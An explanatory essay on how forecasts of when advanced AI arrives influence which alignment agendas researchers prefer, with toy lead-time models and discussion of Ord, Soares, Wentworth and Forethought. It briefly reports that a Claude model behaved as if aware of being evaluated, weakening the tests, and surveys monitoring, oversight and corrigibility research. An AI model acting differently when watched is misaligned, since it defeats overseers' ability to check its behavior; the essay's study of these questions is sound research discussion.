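# How AI timelines affect which alignment research agendas researchers favor

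## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Alignment researchers pursue several research programs, called agendas, and disagree about which would still help once AI becomes far more capable than people. They also disagree about when that will happen. A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have published such distributions, but in conversation most people shorten theirs to a single year. The broadest threshold in common use is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilizational scale. The claim is that the disagreement over dates causes a good part of the disagreement over agendas.

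Two hypothetical researchers, Ines and Tomas, agree on every technical fact about two agendas. One is a set of monitoring tools that would be ready within a year and would catch most misbehavior by AI about as capable as people, but would probably fail against anything much smarter. The other is a mathematical theory of agency that needs fifteen years of work and would apply to AI of any capability. Ines expects transformative AI in three years, so she ranks monitoring first because the theory would come twelve years too late. Tomas expects transformative AI in twenty years, so he ranks the theory first. It would be done with five years to spare, while monitoring tools built for the models of 2026 would probably be obsolete long before anyone needed them. If the two swapped forecasts, they would also swap rankings, even though their views of the agendas themselves had not changed.

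Suppose they argue in public and neither mentions a date. Ines calls the theory impractical, Tomas calls monitoring a patch, and a listener concludes that they disagree about the science. The timeline is a hidden variable here, meaning an unstated belief that drives their judgments.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) states that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to be relevant and valuable for transformative AI if people expect it sooner. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans built on techniques that are ready now look best in the 2027 world, and projects that take a long time to produce results look best in the later ones.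 However, Forethought's examples of slow projects are things like outreach to students and support for junior politicians, so applying the comparison to alignment research requires a further inference.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates strategies that make sense only under particular AGI timelines from investments worth making under any timeline, and counts safety research and evaluation capacity at the leading AI companies among the latter. If that is right, a company's forecast should have little effect on whether it funds safety research, and would more likely affect how it divides the money.

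### The main agendas

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent overview of the field, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reports a high level of agreement on the priorities, but says that not all contributors agree on how to rank them. It does not explain the difference in ranking, and differing views on timelines are one possible reason. Bengio and colleagues also point out that scientists do not know what goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most alignment research aims at behavior.

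*Training methods and scalable oversight.* Developers shape current models partly by training them on human judgments of their answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight is research on what to do when they cannot. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making the most of limited human oversight. By 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Typical techniques give a weaker overseer more computing power, or have capable systems debate each other in front of a judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which cites both definitions, finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

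*Evaluation and monitoring.* Evaluations test a model's abilities and tendencies before and after release, and monitors watch what it does in use. Nearly every leading developer has some of both. Evaluations are weakest when a model behaves differently under test. Bengio and colleagues report that the testing organization Apollo Research could not treat its results on Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often wrote that it seemed to be in an evaluation. Similarly, training a model on a monitor's verdicts risks making those verdicts less reliable.

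*Interpretability* is the attempt to understand how a model represents concepts and computes its answers internally. It includes two projects that take very different amounts of time. The longer one is to reverse-engineer a network completely. The shorter one, which the annual Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists as *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), uses lightweight tools to detect things like hidden goals now. These tools include probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal activity. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how often the newer techniques beat simpler baselines.

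*Formal verification* aims to prove mathematically that a system, or the code and containment around it, has some safety property. Its proponents hope for quantitative assurances like those engineers give for jet engines and nuclear reactors. As of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier models behave.

*Foundational theory* is research into what an agent, a goal or a concept is, before the answer is applied to any particular machine. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) places agent foundations and natural abstractions, among others, in this category. Agent foundations covers formal theories of agency and decision-making, while natural abstractions research builds on the hypothesis that very different minds would settle on the same high-level concepts. Work on corrigibility, the property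 of an AI that lets an authorized person change its goals or shut it down, is closely related. The earlier edition of the Singapore document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), groups corrigibility with agent foundations and includes the question of whether an AI that improves itself would keep its original goals.

### "Will not scale" and "will not be ready"

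A method is scalable if it would still work on systems more capable than people. Some agendas explicitly aim to test this. In weak-to-strong generalization, for example, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) reports that researchers plan to track whether their techniques fail as capabilities grow and to measure where the supervision breaks down. It estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on this full time.

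An agenda's readiness is separate from whether it would work on superhuman systems. Readiness depends on the date and on the agenda's lead time, the years between starting the work and having something a developer can apply to a real system. A lab could try debate between AI systems now, but the 2025 Singapore document warns that the technique might fail against a superhuman debater. A theory of agency might hold for any system but be finished too late to use.

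In conversation, "that won't scale" can mean that a technique will fail on a smarter system, or that nobody will get it working at the necessary size before the deadline. Someone who means the latter should reconsider after a new timeline forecast, while someone who means the former has much less reason to.

The chance that an agenda helps is roughly the chance that it finishes in time multiplied by the chance that the result then works on the AI that exists. Timelines directly affect the chance of finishing. They also affect the chance of working, because AI that arrives within a few years will probably resemble today's models, and AI that arrives in twenty may not. Forethought raises a version of this point. Developers first train current models on enormous amounts of human text, which gives the models a deep understanding of human values and may make it unusually easy to train them to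 act on those values afterwards. Superintelligence is especially likely to come from this approach if timelines are short. A researcher who accepts this has some reason to think ordinary training methods would still work, but would have less reason if they expected superintelligence in 2045. So even a judgment that sounds purely technical, such as "this would work on superhuman AI", can depend on a timeline.

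Researchers can state openly how timelines affect their choice of agenda. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes "anytime mitigations", which a developer can apply whenever they are needed, from foundational explorations that could take many years and might bring greater safety. The paper concentrates on anytime mitigations because its researchers cannot rule out that AGI could arrive early.

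### How far apart the forecasts are

AI timelines can explain much about which alignment agendas researchers favor only if people's timelines differ by a lot, and they do. Part of the spread comes from forecasters using different thresholds for what counts as advanced AI, so each forecast should appear with its definition.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. In an interview covered by The Decoder (*Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*), he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He expected "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies, to follow three to six years later.

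Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, now expects AGI within two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports this estimate from a Wall Street Journal profile and notes that earlier in 2026 he gave a range of three to five years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to Legg's full AGI. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, Legg's spacing would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, a few years later than Hassabis expects.

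The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) and members of the public, published much later dates in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute counts a system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median of 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, a crude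 multiplication of the experts' median answers gives a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

Differing definitions of AGI certainly explain some of the gap between the 2029 and 2050 forecasts. The panel's threshold has a cost limit, must hold in every occupation, and requires a majority of panelists to agree that it has been met. Legg's minimal AGI is far easier to reach. But Hassabis's threshold is not obviously easier than the panel's, and their forecasts are still two decades apart. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same after his company released GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition. Some forecasters avoid the term and pick something narrower, such as the "Automated Coder" of *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), an AI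 that the leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers.

The panel's later dates deserve some discount. In the same survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. An 18-month record is weak evidence about 2050, but it does suggest earlier dates.

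Ines's three years, then, is roughly Hassabis's forecast, and Tomas's twenty is a little shorter than the panel's. Both are ordinary positions.

### What would count for and against the claim

If timelines drive the choice of agenda, people with the same forecast should mostly agree on agendas, and people whose timelines shorten should shift toward work with shorter lead times. Evidence against the claim would include researchers who share a forecast but rank the agendas in opposite orders because they disagree about whether some method could ever work, and forecasts that shorten by a decade without a change in the research people do.

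A correlation between researchers' timelines and the agendas they favor would not show that timelines cause the preference. The preference can instead affect the timeline, since someone who has spent ten years on agent foundations has a motive to believe there is time to finish. A third belief can also affect both. A researcher who thinks that today's language models cannot lead to transformative AI will tend to expect it later, and will also see little point in studying how to train them. If that researcher became convinced that AI would arrive in five years by some other route, they might well still have a low opinion of language-model research. A third belief of this kind would make timelines look more important than they are. The quantity worth estimating is how much of the published disagreement would remain if everyone held the same forecast.

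Four kinds of evidence bear on that quantity. Arguments can establish that a deadline ought to change the value of an agenda, and by how much under given lead times, but they cannot show that anyone reasons this way. Documents, mainly the safety plans that companies and research groups publish, show which reasons people give, but people may have come up with those reasons after making their choice. Cases of organizations that changed both their forecasts and their research show which change came first, but there are few such cases, and other things usually changed in the same months. Surveys cover many more researchers, but they are useful here only when the same people answered questions about both timelines and priorities.

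## How a deadline changes the value of a research agenda

The argument that timelines should affect the choice of research is older than today's language models. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked when an hour of work against a global catastrophe does the most good, given that such work will probably continue for decades. He described one effect that favors waiting and four that favor starting early.

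Nearsightedness is the effect that favors waiting. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learns that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. Nobody could blame her for not knowing, but she would have achieved more by starting once the problem was clearer.

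On the other hand, a change of direction is worth more the earlier it happens, because the benefit lasts longer. The same is true of education and other lasting improvements to a person's or an organization's abilities. Early work can also increase the labor available later. Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause in its early days could well produce a hundred hours of labor. The last effect he described is serial depth. Research that has to go through many stages in order, like a skyscraper built one story at a time, must start early because adding people at the end brings diminishing returns. Ord was least confident in this effect. He couldn't tell how many years ahead such work has to begin, and the examples he knew from the business literature covered a couple of years at most.

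In 2014 he worked from a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median respondent gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The median among leading researchers was 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he thought it plausible that specific technical research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction was worth about ten times as much if done early, though both figures are guesses.

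Ord's advice only partly supports Tomas, the hypothetical researcher who turns to theory because he expects AI in twenty years. Ord recommended that people with decades to spare recruit, plan and build up flexible resources, and leave most technical research for later. Ord allowed for some early research where it would attract academics and donors, or show which parts of a risk to focus on. Serial depth is the only effect that gives Tomas a direct reason to start on foundational theory now, and it is the one Ord was least sure of.

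If AI is three years away, most of the reasons for holding back disappear. The threat is close enough to see fairly clearly, and new recruits have little time to recruit others. Owen Cotton-Barratt drew this contrast in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a reply to Ord, although he counted AI within two decades as "soon". If AI comes soon, he favors direct work on a solution, perhaps with assumptions about what kind of AI will arise, so that researchers have at least some cases solved. If it comes later, he favors recruitment and a more comprehensive approach. He also thought uncertainty about the date was a reason to do more direct work now, because only people working today can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will have a chance to prepare for a late one. How much extra weight this gives early dates depends on the leverage of work aimed at them, about which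 Forethought is more skeptical.

### Serial and parallel research

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long associated with agent foundations, put much more weight on serial depth, the amount of research that has to be done in sequence. His toy model supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of those into five-year blocks and work on them in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four lines of work that take 25 years each, and adding people doesn't shorten them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves all four lines unfinished, even if it completes the other 900 person-years.

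Soares distinguished parallel from serial research to argue against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by the alignment progress they make along the way, but the distinction also matters for choosing an agenda. Work close to the behavior of existing systems is mostly parallel, because many people can make observations at once, while work that depends on finding the right concepts is mostly serial. He cites fields such as mathematical analysis and quantum physics, where in his reading one generation developed its technical skill around slightly wrong concepts, and the next had enough skill and youth to replace them. If alignment takes three such rounds, a five-year crash program will fall short no matter how many people join it.

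The effect of a deadline depends on whether one kind of research can replace the other. In Soares's model it can't, because alignment requires all 1,000 person-years of serial and parallel work. Someone who believes the model and expects AGI in ten years gains nothing by switching to parallel work, because the serial work takes 25 years and would be unfinished when AGI arrives. Alignment research of either kind helps only if AGI takes more than 25 years, and in that case the serial work needs to start now. So this person has reason to work on theory, or to try to delay AGI, even with a short forecast. Another researcher with the same forecast may think that parallel work alone would make AI of roughly human ability safe enough, and would do that instead.

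In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Ryan Kidd, who works at the alignment training program MATS, worried that short timelines might leave too little serial time for the existing teams. He therefore wanted the field to run more projects at once, preferably ones that would fail for different reasons. Soares agrees that serial time is scarce, but he wants to protect it rather than plan around the shortage.

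Nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial, but *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) compares its scale with that of other efforts, using estimates from Claude and ChatGPT. By these estimates, alignment research has taken 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far, with a central figure of about 10,000. Steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 over two centuries. Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program took about 3.5 million, and the US government got much of that done within two decades by spending heavily. P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, has taken mathematicians only 3,000 to 6,000 in the 55 years since Stephen Cook framed it. Few people can work on that question, and money does little to make the next idea come sooner.

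The post treats alignment as more like the painstaking engineering behind air and nuclear safety than like P versus NP, and gives a rough guess that 10% to 20% of the work is done. If that work took 10,000 person-years, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000, and a larger field could do most of it faster. These numbers are very uncertain (some of the two chatbots' ranges don't overlap). The analogy matters more than the totals, because someone who sees alignment as safety engineering can respond to a near deadline by hiring, which wouldn't help if alignment were like P versus NP.

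### A model of lead times

A small model shows how a forecast alone can reverse a ranking. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each agenda has a payoff, which is how much it would help if researchers finished it in time, and a lead time. Its value is the payoff multiplied by the probability that AI arrives after the lead time has passed:

value = payoff × P(arrival date > lead time)

Suppose monitoring tools have a payoff of 2 and take one year to develop, a well-tested interpretability method has a payoff of 5 and takes four years, and a theory of agency has a payoff of 12 and takes twelve years. Someone who expects AI soon gives a probability of 0.9 that it has not arrived after one year, 0.35 after four years and 0.1 after twelve. Someone who expects it later gives 0.99, 0.85 and 0.55.

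| Agenda | Payoff | Lead time | Value on the short forecast | Value on the long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools | 2 | 1 year | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| Interpretability method | 5 | 4 years | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| Theory of agency | 12 | 12 years | 1.2 | 6.6 |

Monitoring ranks first and theory last under the short forecast, and the order reverses under the long forecast, even though the payoffs and lead times are the same. The value of monitoring barely changes, because there is almost certainly time to finish it under either forecast, while the value of theory rises more than fivefold. A wrong forecast therefore causes a much larger error in judging the value of slow research than of fast research.

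If the payoff of the theory doubles to 24 under the same short forecast, its value becomes 24 × 0.1 = 2.4, and it beats both alternatives. A researcher who expects AI very soon can therefore consistently rank theory first, if they think it would help enough. Someone who knows only that a researcher favors agent foundations can't tell whether that researcher expects AI in five years or in thirty.

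In the model, theory beats monitoring on the short forecast if its payoff is above 18, and on the long forecast if its payoff is above 3.6. So if two researchers agree that the payoff is between 3.6 and 18, their forecasts determine which agenda each prefers, and agreeing on a forecast would settle their disagreement. Above 18 both prefer theory, and below 3.6 both prefer monitoring. The range from 3.6 to 18 is fivefold, which is not very wide for this subject. One researcher may think that a theory of agency is the only thing that would work on superhuman AI, and another that it has no application to neural networks at all. Their estimates of theory's payoff could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and agreeing on a date would not narrow that gap.

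The model makes several simplifications that affect its result. A one-year project can wait, so someone with a long forecast could begin with theory and build the monitoring tools much later, when the systems that need them exist, which strengthens the case for starting with theory. Nearsightedness weakens that case, because a theory started twelve years ahead is more likely to address the wrong problem, so its expected payoff should be lower. The model also describes one person's choice, not a whole field's. The thousandth monitoring researcher adds less than the first, so a field where everyone had the short forecast should probably still pay a few people to do theory. Finally, the model treats lead times as fixed, but Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, expects AI labor to complete long projects that people leave unfinished.

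### Whether only very short timelines matter

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on natural abstractions, argues in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022) that whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away changes few decisions, though it may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival. He estimates that at any given time it would take about 18 months to implement the field's best current idea, test it a little and deploy it. If AGI takeoff, meaning the rapid rise of AI to far beyond human level, is further off than that, in his view researchers should use the time to improve their understanding and look for better ideas. He accepts that experiments and engineering, rather than theory, may be the best way to understand more. He would invest in brilliant beginners if takeoff is more than about five years away, and otherwise hire experienced people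 who can contribute immediately.

The 18-month threshold is based on software engineering. Wentworth explained to a commenter, Thane Ruthenis, that a competent team takes about that long to finish a complicated software project, and that projects that take longer have usually run into unsolved research problems. He considers 18 months an upper bound and six months more likely. He told another commenter that the threshold gets even shorter if automation cuts the time further.

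In Wentworth's account, researchers keep improving their best idea until they stop and build it, rather than choosing among agendas with fixed completion dates. Only the building has a lead time. Ines, who chose monitoring because she expects AI in three years, would on this view spend the next year and a half trying to understand the problem better. But she doesn't know when AI will arrive. On the short forecast in the model above, the chance that it arrives within 18 months is roughly one in five (interpolating between the first and fourth years), and Wentworth says that timelines matter once that chance is nontrivial.

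The most persistent critic in the thread, a commenter called sudo, objected that some strategies, such as work on defining agency, are unlikely to succeed without a lot of time but would be very valuable if they did. Others bring small gains quickly, such as better ways of confining an AI, which might provide a few extra weeks. Sudo compared this to self-driving cars. A company that wants an impressive demonstration soon will rely on detailed maps, special road markings and many hand-written rules, while a company that wants to solve driving in general will work on better machine learning.

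Wentworth replied that this was a crux and that he mostly disagreed. He expects the foundational progress that matters to come from convergent subproblems, obstacles that many approaches share. Solving one opens up a range of strategies, some of which produce results early. His own work on abstraction began as a contribution to agent foundations and turned out to be potentially relevant to interpretability tools. He thinks work on agency that doesn't address a shared obstacle is probably on the wrong track anyway.

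If he is right, the model above undervalues theory, since it gives an unfinished agenda no value. Suppose the theory of agency yields something worth 3 of its 12 points after four years, and the other 9 after twelve. On the short forecast its value becomes 3 × 0.35 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.95, slightly more than monitoring's 1.8. On the long forecast it is 7.5. Theory now ranks first on both, so the researchers would favor the same agenda despite their different forecasts. The value of partial results is therefore at least as important as the date, and researchers could check it by looking at what theoretical agendas have so far contributed to practical ones.

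Sudo also pointed out that hiring engineers to put the best current idea into production models could be a waste if AI is decades away and very important if it is close. Wentworth did not dispute the principle. When asked what he would think if deployment took five years, he said he would care a little about whether AI was 10 or 100 years away, but still mostly not about 30 versus 100. So his conclusion depends on his estimate of the lead time. Finally, Sudo objected that "develop better ideas" is vague advice, because many ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines.

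Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought that theorists run out of time much earlier than 18 months before AGI. Contributions to a technology tend to come in order of abstraction, with exploratory scientists first and engineers last. Other people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers experimented with flyers. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory that will shape it already exists, and someone starting a research career that will produce nothing for five years will be too late. With less than five years left, the best option might be to become a research engineer quickly. This is a reason to discount even theory that is finished before AGI, because the teams building AGI may have settled on an approach by then. However, one historical example is weak evidence for a ten-year cutoff.

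*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a reply from later in 2022, accepts most of Wentworth's premises but disagrees with the conclusion. It forecasts AGI in ten years, give or take five, with about a 5% chance that an unexpected discovery sets off explosive self-improvement within five years. It argues that because the field might have as little as five years, mentoring and research that needs many serial hours are worth less. This is correct, but a 5% chance of early arrival reduces the value of a five-year project by just 5%, which would only change the order of agendas that were nearly tied. The rest of the reduction has to come from the main forecast, in which five years is at the early end.

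In 2022, Wentworth noted that most forecasters were very confident takeoff wouldn't happen within 18 months. By December 2026, some respected forecasts are close to his thresholds of 18 months and five years. Shane Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, which implies a large chance of it within the next year and a half, although minimal AGI is not takeoff. Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years falls between the two thresholds. By Wentworth's rule, people who share Hassabis's forecast should already change whom they recruit and train, and should come close to changing what they research. People who share the expert panel's median of 2050 should change neither.

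### Less time and a different kind of AI

In the best-received comment under Wentworth's post, Daniel Paleka argued that timelines also affect what kind of AI researchers should prepare for. Whether AGI comes in under ten years or in ten to thirty is closely related to whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones, and he thought this mattered more for research directions than anything Wentworth had accounted for. Interpretability methods for transformers, the neural network design used in today's language models, might fail completely on another design, for reasons unrelated to an AI hiding anything. Of Anthropic's 2022 interpretability findings, Paleka thought only the work around superposition had a chance of carrying over. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

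Wentworth agreed that the question of which architecture will take off first was highly relevant, and said that answering it was the main way work on timelines provides value. He insisted that it was separate from the question of timing, though, because in his view the architecture determines the date and not the reverse. He thought people who forecast timelines would do more useful work by asking directly about the architecture or its properties.

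Adam Jermyn disagreed, arguing that the date of AGI can also affect which design achieves it first. If humanity lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, he would expect AGI much later, for reasons unrelated to which design he thought would get there first. The delay would give researchers time to discover more efficient designs that nobody can build today. Wentworth accepted a narrower version, that the time until the current architecture takes off affects whether another overtakes it. Jermyn's example seems enough to show that the date and the design can each influence the other.

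The time left before AGI and its similarity to current AI can vary separately. If all AI development halted for ten years and companies then resumed with the same language models, research on monitoring transformers would keep its value, and theorists would gain ten years. If a researcher still expected AGI in ten years but became convinced that it would come from a design unlike today's, they would have as much time as before, but transformer interpretability would lose most of its value to them.

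The model's invented numbers illustrate the relative size of these effects. Suppose monitoring tools have a 0.9 chance of working on the AI that arrives under the short forecast and a 0.4 chance under the long one, while the theory of agency applies to any design. On the short forecast, the value of monitoring falls slightly, from 1.8 to 1.62. On the long forecast it falls from 1.98 to 0.79, so the value of theory rises from about three times that of monitoring to about eight times. A large part of a long-timeline researcher's preference for theory may therefore come from expecting unfamiliar AI. Someone who expects AI in twenty years but thinks it will descend directly from today's models has a much weaker reason to drop current empirical work.

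In *Foom and doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes bases his research agenda on the design he expects superintelligence to have. He expects it to come from a new paradigm modeled on the learning algorithms of the human brain, and estimates that more than 95% of people working on alignment, safety and governance expect it to come from large language models. His forecast for the new paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years", a range that includes Tomas's forecast and comes close to Ines's. He doesn't consider the difference between 5 and 25 years very relevant to decisions, and says he spends little time thinking about it. He works on the safety of brain-like AGI now, while it still looks irrelevant to everyone else, because he expects very little warning between the first impressive systems and superintelligence.

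In the terms of the model, Byrnes gives most research on language models a low payoff at every date. Progress since June 2025 counts against part of his reasoning. At that time he expected language models to remain productivity tools, like code editors, and not to become autonomous researchers. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of how an answer might be simple in hindsight and still elude people for a long time. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the company's language model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), which maintain a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof makes it more likely that language models will themselves reach or discover whatever comes next, so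 his agenda depends more on the premise that they won't. It doesn't affect his point that a researcher who holds this premise can mostly ignore the date.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* tentatively claims that humanity doesn't yet have all the ideas it needs to make AGI. On this view, ideas on the scale of gradient descent or universal computation come from great thinkers, and many of them have to come one after another. This is Soares's point about serial research applied to building AI as well as to aligning it. Believing that understanding of intelligence advances one hard idea at a time is a reason both to expect AGI late and to think that work on alignment theory should start early. Someone with this belief would have a long timeline and a theoretical agenda, as the claim about timelines predicts, even if the forecast hadn't influenced their choice of agenda.

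## Which arrival dates to plan for

Two researchers with the same forecast can plan for different years because they may disagree about leverage. Leverage is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if AI arrived on a particular date. The weight a date gets in someone's plans should be proportional to its probability times its leverage. The lead-time model above left out leverage by treating a finished project as equally useful whenever AI arrived.

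Suppose Ines and Tomas now agree on a forecast, with a 30% chance that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 40% in 2035 and 30% in 2045. They also agree that monitoring tools would be worth 1 unit on any of those dates, and that a theory of agency, finished around 2040, would be worth 4 units in 2045 and nothing before. Tomas gives a unit the same weight on every date, so monitoring scores 1, the theory scores 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and he chooses the theory. Ines doubles the weight on 2027 because she thinks safety work does twice as much good if AI comes then. For her, monitoring scores 2 × 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.3 and the theory still scores 1.2, so she chooses monitoring. They share a forecast but still disagree about how much each date should count.

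### The usual case for early dates

People who give early dates extra weight, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team does, usually do so partly because preparation for them is neglected. Cotton-Barratt points out that only people working today can prepare for an early arrival, so many of the easier useful projects are still open to them. This reason holds only if additional work becomes less useful as a field grows.

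The other reason is that an early arrival is more dangerous. Forethought expects AI that comes soon to improve faster once it can do AI research, which gives people less time to react. Faster improvement would also weaken one of the main defenses, using older, trusted models to monitor newer ones and help train them. The older models can't do this well if the newer ones become much more capable.

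However, a higher risk does not always give researchers more leverage. A 90% risk that nobody knows how to reduce offers less leverage than a 20% risk that a good team could halve. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an edition of his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027. If he is right, the most dangerous arrival date may be one for which alignment research can achieve little.

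### Forethought's comparison of three dates

In January 2026 Forethought argued that the usual case leaves out how much the future would be worth if people avoided an AI takeover. Its three scenarios differ in who builds the decisive systems and what the world looks like at the time.

If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American labs will very likely have done it. Progress then speeds up quickly, probably through better software alone. Few governments, and few industries outside software, have adopted much AI, and no binding international agreement exists. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies but has no time to spend most of the money. If automation happens in 2035, the United States probably still leads, but China might, and other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, perhaps after a slump in AI.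 Society has had a decade to get used to systems at least as good as today's. If it happens in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower, so researchers might have a long time to use human-level AI for safety work.

Most alignment research aims to prevent a takeover, and Forethought values such work as follows:

value = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

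Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated the second term. To simplify, they assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that any one of four other failures would rule out such a future. The table gives their estimates of the chance that the world avoids each failure, assuming it has avoided those in the rows above.

| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
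|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Having enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
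| Product, as Forethought lists it | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The future is worth 1.29 times as much if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027 on Mia's figures, and 1.54 times as much on Will's. Forethought's estimate that the future is worth 30% to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones comes from these figures. Their totals differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because Will thinks it far less likely that enough people will have good values, but only the ratio between dates affects which date to plan for.

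Forethought also estimates that the future is worth 55% to 90% more on medium timelines than on long ones, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045. The top of that range looks too high, because Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting this lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

The 30% to 50% figure depends heavily on the least certain estimates. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason short timelines are worse, but that row raises the 2035 total by only 5% for Mia and 8% for Will. The rows on values and reflection raise it by 10% to 22% each. Mia describes the figures in both rows as "illegible guesses", and Will felt particularly unsure about reflection. They began by expecting long timelines to have the most valuable futures, changed their minds while making the estimates,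 and warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could rank short timelines highest. They think that including the value of the future in the calculation matters more than the numbers themselves.

The numbers do give a break-even condition. Someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 has more leverage in 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there (1.3 on Mia's figures). Forethought sets aside how likely each date is. With the probabilities put back, planning for 2027 is better when

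P(2027) × risk reduction in 2027 > 1.3 to 1.5 × P(2035) × risk reduction in 2035

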